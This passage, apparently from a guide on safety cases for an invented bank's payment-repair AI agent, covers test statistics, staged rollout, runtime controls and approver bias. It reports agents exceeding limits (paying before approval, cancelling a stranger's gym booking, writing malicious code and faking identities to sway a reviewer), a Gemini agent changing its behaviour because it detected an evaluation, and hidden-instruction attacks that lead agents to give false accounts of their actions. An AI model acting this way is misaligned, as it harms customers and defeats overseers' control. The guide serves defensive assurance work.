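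Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, goes further in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). She thinks the safety case format itself is at fault. People tend to notice and favour evidence for what they already believe (confirmation bias), so an engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety. An engineer asked to show how the same system could kill someone would look for and find different evidence. Leveson also worries that a regulator who reads a persuasive case will adopt its author's point of view.

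By the time somebody writes the safety case for the payment-repair agent, the bank will have paid for the agent and promised the savings, so it may want the case to conclude that the agent is safe. Six months of smooth running in a trial could also lead people to assume the agent is safe, as 30 years of flying did with the Nimrod.

### Replies, and the evidence on harm

Peter Ladkin (2014), a system safety specialist, answered the argument about regulators on an engineers' mailing list. He asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, it does not plague the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation, where formal safety cases are not the usual method. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* includes a similar reply, that companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems and assessors treat it the same way. Both replies are impressions of experienced people,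 with no counts to support them. They also concern only assessors, so they don't address bias in the person who writes the safety case.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), reject some criticisms as false, such as the idea that engineers always write the case at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Their concession carries some weight because all three worked at York, which has worked on safety cases for decades.

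Defeaters and dissent reports partly help because they make someone responsible for looking for faults. They fail if that person also wants the launch to go ahead. The bank can reduce the danger further by doing its hazard analysis before anyone writes C0, and by having the fraud investigator, rather than the product team, write the first defeaters. Its directors will still need their own way to challenge the result.

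It is unclear whether safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues note that nobody has established whether most safety activities work or are worth the cost. In the British offshore industry, inspection, equipment and management all changed after Piper Alpha, so it is hard to credit any improvement to the safety case alone. No study seems to have tested whether safety cases work for AI agents either.

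A bank that writes a safety case can at least keep its own evidence by counting the defeaters people raised and how many led to a changed limit, control or claim before launch. The fraud investigator's objection changed two rules in the payment system. If an 80-page case changed nothing about the agent, the bank would have good reason to suspect that the people who wrote it had set out to confirm what they already believed.

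## Test the agent against the limits

The safety case for the invented payment-repair agent has no evidence yet for C3, the claim that its errors are rare enough. The criterion allows 1 wrong release in 10,000. A small test can't show that the agent meets this limit. If the bank tested it on 500 payments, an agent with ten times the allowed error rate would get all of them right about 60% of the time.

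The bank doesn't need to count breaches of the £5,000 limit, because one is enough to disprove the claim that the limit holds. Failed attempts to breach the limit can't prove that claim, so the bank relies on the payment system's design and has staff try to get past the limit. By contrast, one error doesn't disprove a claimed error rate, and enough correct payments can support it.

A test of a rate can also be inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents whose answers vary, gives one of three verdicts, which are pass, fail and inconclusive. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 trials. Its score is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the bottom of the range rises to just above 85% and the agent passes.

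### The rule of three

Suppose the agent gets each payment wrong with probability *p*, and one error makes another no more likely. The chance that *n* payments all go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that could plausibly produce a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So after *n* independent trials with no failure, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule is slightly cautious for small tests. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, the exact limits are 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, compared with 15% and 6% under the rule.

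The 95% means that an agent worse than the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean run, not that this agent has a 95% chance of being good enough.

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the bank needs 30,000 payments without an error, which is three months of the example agent's volume. If one payment goes wrong, the bank needs about 47,000 payments in total. Over that many payments, an agent at the limit would make about 4.74 errors on average (np ≈ 4.74), and would make no more than one only 5% of the time.

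| Wrong releases in the test | Payments needed | Time at 10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3 months |
| 1 | 47,000 | Nearly 5 months |
| 2 | 63,000 | Just over 6 months |
| 3 | 78,000 | Nearly 8 months |

*CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software that learns by trial and error, reports the same growth in the number of trials for a much looser limit. Showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

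If the agent made no errors in 30,000 payments, that would support the claim that it meets the bank's criterion. Seven or more errors would defeat the claim, since an agent exactly at the limit would make that many only about 3% of the time. One to six errors would be inconclusive.

Agents that meet the limit will often fail this test. An agent that makes errors at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of processing 30,000 payments without a mistake. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74%.

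The bank also has to choose the test's length before starting. If it plans 30,000 payments but will extend the test to 47,000 if it sees one error, an agent exactly at the limit has about an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. Allowing a second extension raises that to about 9%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes how this usually happens, with a team watching a dashboard and shipping when the number looks good.

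The same paper offers a certificate that remains valid however often the team checks the results. It works like a bet that the agent's error rate is below the limit. The score starts at 1, rises a little with each correct payment and drops sharply with each error. If the agent's error rate is at or over the limit, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the bank can stop the test as soon as it does. This method needs a longer test. With one reasonable choice of stake, the invented agent would need about 37,000 payments with no errors, and about 20,000 more for each error.

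### What breaks the rule

The rule assumes that cases are independent. Fifty weekly payments from one company, all missing the same digit, are closer to one case than to fifty. If the correlation of 0.01 from the earlier example of a month-long trial applied across all 30,000 payments, an agent five times worse than the limit would still have about a 75% chance of a clean test. The bank should therefore count distinct kinds of repair as well as payments. It can run a difficult case ten times to see whether the agent's answer varies, but those runs count as one case towards the 30,000.

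The sample must also resemble the work. A test that runs from February to April misses the December rush, and a set of past payments that leaves out the ones clerks gave up on makes the job look easier than it is. *Bellman Language Models* adds that the count starts again when the mix of tasks changes. Thieves are the extreme case because they change the mix on purpose, so no run of honest payments can put a 95% limit on how often a hidden instruction would succeed.

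The count also has to start again when the model version changes. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 AI models on spending a client's money. On the tasks with dishonest sellers, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 77% and Fable 5.2 passed 96%. The newer version did better, but the bank could not have known that without testing again.

The hardest condition to check is that somebody would notice an error. If the bank's checks catch only three quarters of wrong payments, it needs 40,000 apparently clean payments to allow for the errors they miss. The bank can estimate the share of errors its checks catch by planting known errors among the payments that staff check.

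Totals are a particularly weak check. In *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), agents had to split $40,000 among three business partners. In 15 of 32 attempts, the payments added up to $40,000, but one partner received $165 too much and the others too little. For a held payment, the checker has to confirm the payee, the amount and the agent's authority to release it.

### Four stages

The invented bank can gather its evidence in four stages, each of which puts a little more money at risk.

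| Stage | What happens | Pass mark | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | The agent repairs 47,000 past payments in a copy of the bank's systems | At most one wrong release | At the second, stop, fix the cause and start again on fresh cases |
| 2. Shadow running | The agent and the clerks repair the same 30,000 live payments, and only the clerks' repairs take effect | No wrong releases | At the first, stop and find the cause; any change to the agent sends it back to replay |
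| 3. Capped pilot | The agent releases 50 payments a day of up to £500 for two months, and clerks check every one the same day | At most one wrong release, with a known cause; two surprise drills stop the agent within 15 minutes | Suspend at the first wrong release and end the pilot at the second |
| 4. Wider release | One month each at 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 payments, with the payment limit rising to £5,000 | At most one wrong release at each step | A second sends the agent back a step; a never event switches it off |

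Replay takes little effort because the bank already has 120,000 past payments a year. One year's payments provide two fresh sets of 47,000 and leave 26,000 for the developers. The sets have to stay separate. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when a business can rely on an agent, does this on a smaller scale. It sets the agent's thresholds on one group of cases, freezes them and measures success on 375 others.

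Past records are not always correct. In the earlier example, the clerks' process let about 1 payment in 8,000 go to the wrong account, so about six of the 47,000 past payments would be wrong. Somebody has to investigate every case where the agent and the record disagree, and even that won't catch an agent that repeats a clerk's mistake. Benchmarks contain errors too. In τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks had errors, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

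Replay should also include rare cases. Hsu and colleagues list scenarios to cover, including tasks just outside the agent's scope, tool failures, conflicting instructions, stale data, hostile text, and situations where the agent should pause safely. They also want a record of which conditions the tests missed.

*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, describes a method for writing such scenarios. Financial experts filled in a worksheet for each use of AI, listing its users, intended outcomes, good and bad impacts, and measures of success. A language model then expanded six uses, such as writing credit memos and reporting suspicious activity, into 107 scenarios. People reviewed the titles first, then the main elements, then the full stories. The six uses do not include payment repair,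 and nobody had yet run tests based on the scenarios. The bank could still copy the worksheet, and should have payments staff review the scenarios.

In shadow running, the clerks must not see the agent's answer before giving their own, or they may copy it. The pilot then tests what a shadow run can't, such as whether the agent releases a payment twice when the system is slow to respond. Its 50 payments of £500 put at most £25,000 at risk in a day, which is the bank's limit for one serious fault. Even if all 2,100 pilot payments are correct, they only show that the error rate is below about 1 in 700. But an agent with an error rate exactly at the limit would make two or more errors in only about 2% of such pilots, so a second error is good reason to stop.

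The plan is demanding. An agent that makes half the permitted errors would pass both of the first two stages only about 7% of the time, and one that makes a tenth would pass about two thirds of the time. The bank should record every attempt, because an agent at the limit that took the shadow test three times would have a 14% chance of passing at least once. The last three stages take eight months, and the bank needs the supplier to keep the same model version available throughout.

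### How reliable agents are now

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench, and ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data.

The study measures consistency as (2p̂ − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. A task that an agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes three times in five scores 0.04. Scores were low for every model, including the newest. Overall reliability improved only slightly in 24 months, while accuracy rose a good deal. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when a request was reworded. On the airline tasks, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount,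 although the newest models broke fewer rules. The study covers two benchmarks with one set-up for each, and a language model judged the violations.

Rupawalla's tests are closer to a bank's work. Four models made eight attempts at each of 50 tasks in two simulated banks. The highest rate of complete success was 55%, which GPT-6.1 Sol reached on tasks without a follow-up conversation. In nine tasks that required approval, agents moved money in 255 attempts and broke the approval requirements in 41 of them, usually by paying before anyone had approved. Grok 4.7 had no such failures in 67 attempts. Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet handle financial workflows unsupervised. The simulated banks let unapproved payments through, but a real payment system could refuse them.

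Chen and colleagues report much better figures for simple purchases. Three of their 12 models (Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2) passed 79 of 80 payment tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Other models did badly. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, paid all nine. Chen and colleagues ran each task only once, and they work for BlockRun, which runs the service they used to test the models.

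A single run can overstate an agent's reliability. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), agents tried each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row averaged 18% across the tasks. The best model on that measure, Claude Opus 5, reached 48%. *CFAgentBench* (2026) found the same pattern in construction finance, where an older model's success rate fell from 67% on one attempt to 38% for five in a row.

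*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 856 attacks on agents in 31 simulated financial scenarios, using tricks such as hidden instructions and impersonating someone in authority. Between 6.7% and 50% of the attacks worked, depending on the model. In the payment scenarios, the lowest success rate was 6.2%. Newer models have replaced those tested, so today's rates may be lower. A thief can also try several kinds of attack. At least one of eight kinds succeeded against 21% of the weaknesses, even for the model that resisted best by this measure.

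| Study | Best result | Failures per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rupawalla | 55% of attempts fully successful | 4,500 |
| Yang and colleagues | 6.7% of attacks successful | 670 |
| Chen and colleagues | 79 of 80 payment tasks passed | 125 |
| The invented bank's criterion | | 1 |

The gap is less serious than it looks because the benchmarks use deliberately difficult tasks, and a failure may be an unfinished report rather than a lost payment. Most held payments are probably routine. But none of these studies could have shown that an agent meets the bank's limit, even if it had made no errors. By the rule of three, 80 tasks without a payment error show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 27. The published results can help the bank reject a model, but the bank needs to test a model on its own cases before accepting it.

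### Agents that recognise a test

A test predicts an agent's behaviour in use only if the agent behaves the same way when tested. Models are increasingly able to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which nine leading models sorted transcripts into these two categories. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

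The evidence that models behave differently in tests is weaker than the evidence that they recognise them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how they complied with requests, and another in which a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did. These results are somewhat reassuring, but a gap just under 1% would be about 100 times the invented bank's permitted error rate. The studies also measured willingness to follow requests, not payment mistakes.

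Rupawalla reports that while he was developing the benchmark, a Gemini agent that owed a customer $204 considered making one payment, reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions", and paid $121 and $83 instead. The customer lost nothing, but the fictional bank forbids its agent to split payments, and the agent split this one only because it thought the test required it.

Shadow running helps because the payments are real and current, so they contain fewer clues that the agent is being tested. The agent is more likely to detect a test in replay, where it may notice that every date is a year old. Errors are too rare to compare between the two stages, but the bank can compare common behaviour, such as the share of payments the agent leaves on hold. If it holds 12% in replay and 5% in the shadow run, the replay results are poor evidence of how it behaves in live use.

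### Results from the supplier

An agent supplier will usually have test results, but from its own set-up. Hsu and colleagues ask that every result come with an account of how closely the test matched the real setting, including its tools, data, permissions and failure conditions.

Suppose the supplier reports no wrong payees in 50,000 test payments. The rule of three puts the error rate below about 1 in 17,000 for that mix of payments. If only 2,000 of those payments involved the kinds of fault that the bank's agent repairs, the test supports an upper limit of about 1 in 670 for the bank. Choong and colleagues suggest that unrealistic scenarios and simplified or cleaned-up data are among the reasons AI often does worse in real use than in the laboratory.

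The bank should also ask how the supplier counted its tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined claims of zero or near-zero results in AI developers' reports. An OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic made 30 attempts at each task and counted the tasks, and Google counted a challenge as solved if one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used as *n* in the rule of three. A "0%" without any counts is worse, because a developer who rounds to whole numbers could report a rate of 0.4%, or 40 errors in 10,000, as 0%.

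### When the evidence cannot reach the limit

The bank can't collect enough cases to test some of the agent's work in a practical time. The agent proposes only 500 larger payments a month, so collecting 30,000 would take five years. Showing that a never event happens less than once in a million payments would take 3 million payments without one, or 25 years at the agent's volume. The bank therefore has to limit what the agent may do, by continuing to require a person's approval for the larger payments and making the payment system block never events.

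The same approach works while evidence is still building up. After *n* clean payments, the error rate could still be as high as 3/n. To keep the worst case to 12 wrong payments a year, the bank can let the agent release at most:

12 ÷ (3/n) = 4n payments a year

After 9,000 clean payments in shadow running, the agent can take 3,000 payments a month (36,000 a year), and clerks repair the rest. After 30,000 clean payments, it can take the full 10,000 a month.

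This keeps the total number of errors within the limit, but it doesn't limit the error rate. A customer whose payment is among the 3,000 could face a risk as high as 1 in 3,000, more than three times the criterion. The bank can reduce that risk by having a clerk confirm each payee until there is enough evidence that the agent meets the criterion. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, there may never be enough evidence, and the clerks will have to go on confirming payees.

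## Enforce the limits and check human approval

The invented bank's safety case relies on software that refuses forbidden actions and a person who approves each larger payment to control the payment-repair agent's larger payments and never events. Testers can find gaps in the software limits, but an approver can look at every payment and still miss the wrong ones.

### Limits outside the model

A runtime control is a check outside the model that allows, blocks or escalates an action before it takes effect, so a line in the agent's prompt doesn't count. SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, a commentary from September 2026, describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym presumably never meant to let customers cancel each other's places, but its booking software didn't check who was cancelling, so the assistant cancelled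 the place of the person ahead of him and could not restore it.

The same commentary reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 122 formal safety tests of agents. Like the break-ins during AI companies' own tests, this result shows that agents will try forbidden actions, but it doesn't show how often a bank's agent would.

The basic defence is least privilege, which means giving a login only the permissions its job needs. Hsu and colleagues add caps on value and speed, logins that expire, and leaving out dangerous tools. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, also advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools at the planning stage.

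Staff should try to get past these limits by hand, using the agent's own logins, because a test in which the agent never tries to exceed them doesn't show whether they would stop it.

| Limit | Where the bank enforces it | How staff try to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the approved actions | The agent's two logins | Edit a saved payee, then release £5,001 |
| £25,000 in any 15 minutes, £100,000 in any hour | Payment system | Send six payments of £5,000 within a minute; the sixth should wait |
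| No payment that screening has not cleared | Payment system | Submit one that is still in the sanctions queue |
| A log of every attempt, including refusals | A store that neither login can change | Alter yesterday's entries |
| A stop | Payment system, which withdraws both logins | Withdraw them on a busy day and time it |

### One payment through Singapore's SAFR framework

Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) describes how to arrange such checks. The Monetary Authority of Singapore published this industry paper with banks and technology firms on 3 July 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate either.

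Suppose a tenant's £800 rent is on hold because the account number is a digit short. The agent finds the full number in the tenant's earlier payments to the same landlord. Under SAFR it can't simply send the money. It first submits what Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* describes as a governance envelope, a single record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The bank's software then makes four checks, in the order that Fintech News Singapore gives:

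| Check | Question about the £800 | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Does this login belong to a registered agent? | The bank's register of agents |
| Delegated authority | May this agent release sterling payments of this size between UK accounts? | The approved boundary |
| Firm controls | Has screening cleared the payment? Has the tenant paid this account before, with no fraud report and no second account in the same name? | The payment system's own records |
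| Risk thresholds | Would £800 more break the 15-minute or hourly cap? | Running totals in the payment system |

If the payment passes all four, the software releases it and logs the decision. Otherwise, the software can reject it, send it to a person, or release it with a flag for later monitoring. If the agent had already released £24,500 in the past 15 minutes, the £800 payment would exceed the cap and stay on hold. Releasing a payment with a flag is a weak choice for this agent because the money will have gone before anyone reads the flag, so that outcome would suit a customer notice better.

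The last column of the table matters most. The SAFR paper admits that a clever hidden instruction could lead an agent to submit a false but consistent account of what it did, as Boksic (2026) reports in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*. If the software relied on the agent's claim that the tenant had paid the account before, a thief would need to fool only the agent. Boksic writes for a company that sells software for recording this kind of traffic, so he has an interest in the point, but it is correct.

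He also reports that SAFR separates fixed controls, such as exposure limits, from controls that can only estimate the quality of the agent's evidence. The invented bank should use fixed controls for its hard limits, because a second model that grades the evidence could be misled by the same text as the first.

A firm can build the checkpoint into the agent, so that the agent produces the record before each action. It can instead put a gateway in front of existing agents to intercept their calls to other systems. The gateway is the safer design for this bank, provided that the payment system accepts the agent's instructions only through the gateway.

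### The precedent in algorithmic trading

Trading firms had this problem first, because their software places orders faster than anyone can read them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, adds that a firm should be able to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, with a single decision. The UK kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

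RTS 6 also requires limits that act before an order reaches the market. FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet*, part of a technical standard for trading messages, lists maximum order values and price collars, which block orders outside a set price range. Another limit in RTS 6 disables an algorithm after it has repeated a strategy a set number of times, until a designated person turns it back on. The bank could copy this. If one type of repair normally comes up 50 times a day, the payment system could suspend that type at 100 until the payments quality manager has looked at it.

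The American equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. Brokers must have controls designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset credit and capital thresholds, and their chief executives must certify those controls. Unlike RTS 6, the rule doesn't mention a kill function, though the SEC has since faulted a firm for having no procedure to halt a malfunctioning system.

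### Knight Capital

That firm was Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that routed Knight's orders. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. The old function no longer detected when it had filled an order.

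When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending out new orders for each one. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and built up unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million.

Knight's positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its monitoring tool did not show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly work out where they came from.

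Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second, so the account would have reached the $2 million cap in about one second. Knight lost roughly 7% of the value of its positions, which on $2 million is $140,000. The real loss would have been somewhat different, because the account held other positions and Knight's own trading had moved prices. Even so, a working cap would have prevented a ruinous loss.

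The SEC also pointed out that Knight never compared the orders leaving the router with those going in. In the bank's version of this check, the payment system would release each held payment only once, and only for the amount the customer entered.

Knight was already subject to the market access rule when this happened. According to the SEC (2013), which fined it $12 million, Knight had mostly used its reviews to list existing controls and confirm that they worked as intended, instead of considering how the router might malfunction. A bank could make the same mistake with a safety case by testing every control in it without considering whether any are missing.

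Trading is an imperfect model for payments. A price collar blocks an order priced far from the market, but a similar limit on payments would miss £800 sent to the wrong J. Smith because the payment looks ordinary.

### A stop that staff have tested

Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the fault before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and people generally did not read them. Knight also had no written procedure for such an incident. Once trading began, its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still sending orders. One attempt made things worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers.

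The bank therefore has to stop the agent before diagnosing the problem. One person on shift should be able to withdraw the agent's logins without knowing the cause. The payment system then keeps every unreleased payment on hold, including repairs the agent has finished but not sent, and clerks take over under the bank's manual fallback plan. Being able to suspend a single type of repair also helps, because staff may hesitate to stop everything.

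A drill should start with a planted fault rather than a phone call, so that it also measures how long staff take to notice the fault. The bank should run at least one drill with the agent's own platform switched off, because a stop button that depends on the faulty system may not work.

### When to ask a person

A person can't usefully approve everything an agent does. If one approver had to check all 10,500 of the agent's payments a month, they would have about 50 seconds for each, working seven-hour days. Spending five minutes on each would take six people, and the bank would gain little from replacing its clerks with the agent.

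The Financial Stability Board calls for risk-based triggers but leaves the bank to choose them. According to Boksic, SAFR uses five factors to choose an outcome: reversibility, financial size, the effect on the customer, regulatory sensitivity and how unusual the action is. The bank's £5,000 threshold covers only financial size. The bank could add a trigger for the effect on the customer, such as a payment that would empty the account.

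Human approval is the wrong control where a fixed rule would work better. For example, nobody should be able to approve a payment that sanctions screening has stopped, so the payment system should never offer that option.

The approval also has to apply only to the exact action that was approved. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance departments that keep approval outside the AI and tie it to the exact amount, recipient and account, so it no longer counts if the agent changes a digit afterwards. A payment should stay on hold if nobody answers the approval request. If the bank automatically approved unanswered requests after an hour, payments would get the least checking on the busiest afternoons.

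Approvers also need to see the source documents. In the most serious unauthorised action that the AI Security Institute found, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to accept it. A payment agent is unlikely to go that far, but its summaries could still be wrong.

### Why approvers stop looking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to overlook what the machine fails to flag. Hsu and colleagues rely on decades of research into it, some of which measured the size of the effect.

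In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without an aid missed 3%. When the aid recommended something wrong, about two thirds followed it, although the correct readings were in front of them.

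People also miss more failures when an automated system is consistently reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks. Participants caught 82% of its failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. The bank should therefore not give its approvers a second job to fill the quiet periods.

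People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without automation. In a simulated baggage search by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in 100 did. Someone approving a good agent's proposals may see only one wrong payment in 1,000.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

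The percentages won't transfer to the bank, because none of the participants was approving payments and the experiments contained far more errors than a good agent would make. But the studies agree closely enough on the direction of the effect that the bank should measure how its own approvers perform.

### Approval logs and planted errors

The bank can start by checking its logs for how long approvals take and how often approvers edit or reject a proposal, as Hsu and colleagues suggest. If opening the invoice takes a minute and half the approvals arrive within ten seconds, half the proposals are being approved without anyone opening the invoice.

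Slow approvals don't prove careful review, because an approver can open a payment and then do something else. A month without rejections could mean that the agent is good, the approver is careless, or both. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is wrong, a month with 500 proposals will usually contain no errors to reject.

Planted errors can separate these. Hsu and colleagues propose occasionally adding harmless but materially wrong proposals to the queue, catching them before they take effect, and counting how many the approvers spot. The bank could draw these from its hazard log, such as a payment to the wrong J. Smith, an invoice paid twice, or an account number that differs by one digit from the one on the invoice. The payment system must block every planted payment, even if somebody approves it. The bank should also count the good payments that approvers reject, since someone who rejects everything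 would catch every planted error.

If the bank planted 100 wrong proposals among one month's 500 real ones, a sixth of the queue would be wrong, and approvers would be far more alert than usual. Planting ten a month keeps the share near 2%, but reaching 100 takes ten months. Even 2% is about 20 times the assumed real error rate, so the test will probably overstate the share of errors approvers normally catch. The result also applies only while the planting continues, because knowing that some proposals are fake helps keep approvers attentive.

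### What gets past the approver

Suppose the bank's approvers catch 80 of 100 planted errors. The sampling error is roughly:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04

A range of about two standard errors either side of 80% runs from 72% to 88%. The Wilson interval, a slightly more accurate method, gives 71% to 87%.

The bank also needs an error rate for the agent's larger proposals. By the rule of three, six months of 500 proposals with no errors would support a claim of no more than 1 in 1,000, so that is about the best it could justify after half a year. At that rate 6 of the 6,000 proposals a year would be wrong. If approvers miss 20%, about 1.2 get through, at £20,000 each:

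6,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 × £20,000 = £24,000

| Share of errors that approvers catch | Wrong payments that leave in a year | Cost before recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | £120,000 |
| 71% | 1.7 | About £35,000 |
| 80% | 1.2 | £24,000 |
| 87% | 0.8 | About £16,000 |

Under the bank's criterion, the small payments that the agent releases alone may cost at most £9,600 a year. The larger payments, which a person approves, therefore cost more, even at the top of the range. The difference depends partly on payment size and the assumed error rate, and the approver still prevents £96,000 of losses. But a board that saw "human approval" beside the larger payments would probably assume they were safer.

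To bring the cost down to £9,600, approvers would have to catch 92% of errors. The bank could show this with the usual 95% confidence if they missed no more than 3 of 100 planted errors. If approvers caught 80%, the agent would need an error rate of 1 in 2,500, and the bank would need 7,500 error-free proposals, or 15 months, to support that figure. The bank could also lower the amount at risk by sending the largest payments back to clerks.

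### Why the two error rates may not be independent

Written out in full, the chance that a wrong payment leaves the bank is:

P(agent wrong) × P(approver misses it, given that the agent was wrong)

The second factor in the £24,000 figure comes from planted errors, which is sound only if they are as hard to spot as the agent's own. Planted errors may well be easier to spot, because the agent tends to go wrong where the records are misleading, and the approver reads the same records along with a fluent explanation of why the wrong answer is right.

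Suppose five of the year's six errors are obvious, and approvers catch 95% of those. The sixth involves two payees with the same name, and approvers catch only 5% of such errors. The average is still 80%, and 1.2 errors still get through. If the bank adds a second approver who is just as good, both will nearly always miss the sixth error, which leaves about 0.9 errors a year, or £18,000. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 4% of errors, leaving 0.24 a year, or about £5,000.

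The agent and the approvers can also make more errors at the same time. A bad update from the supplier would make the agent wrong more often and send more doubtful payments to the approvers, who would then have less time for each one.

One way to make the mistakes less alike is to hide the agent's answer from the approver, as the bank did with its clerks in shadow running. The approver would see the customer's original instruction and the invoice, look up the payee's account and enter it. The payment system would release the money only if that entry matched the agent's. At five minutes each, the day's 24 or so larger payments would take about two hours.

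This would not help with a forged invoice, since the agent and the approver would both copy the thief's account number from it. For a large payment to an account the customer has never paid, somebody should phone the customer on a number the bank already had on file.

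## Meet the operational-resilience rules

Withdrawing the logins of the invented bank's payment-repair agent stops the payments it was sending to the wrong accounts, along with the correct ones. Clerks take over, but the bank kept only a few of them after it introduced the agent, so held payments begin to pile up. For this situation, operational-resilience rules require a bank to decide in advance how much disruption it can tolerate, and to show that it could restore the service before reaching that limit. The rules in the UK, the EU and Australia apply to any technology, so they cover an agent as soon as a service depends on it.

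### Acceptance criteria and impact tolerances

The bank's limit of 12 wrong releases a year is a risk acceptance criterion. It limits how likely harm is, and an agent that can't meet it shouldn't run. An impact tolerance is the maximum disruption to an important business service that the firm will tolerate, assuming disruption happens. In supervisory statement SS1/21, the PRA tells firms to set this tolerance for a single disruption, regardless of its cause, its probability or how often one might occur.

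A bank needs a plan for an outage of the agent's model even if the supplier promises that the model will be available 99.9% of the time. Over ten years, that still allows 3.65 days without the model. If those days all came in one week, the low probability of the outage wouldn't shorten customers' wait.

It would also be a mistake to treat staying within an impact tolerance as evidence that an agent is safe. A bank with plenty of spare clerks could lose its agent for a month without delaying a payment, yet the same agent might pay someone with the same name as the intended payee every day it was running.

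The two limits can also conflict. Stopping the agent within 15 minutes keeps the loss from a serious fault to £25,000, but customers start waiting as soon as it stops, so a bank that can't manage without its agent will hesitate to stop it.

### How the UK rules reach the agent

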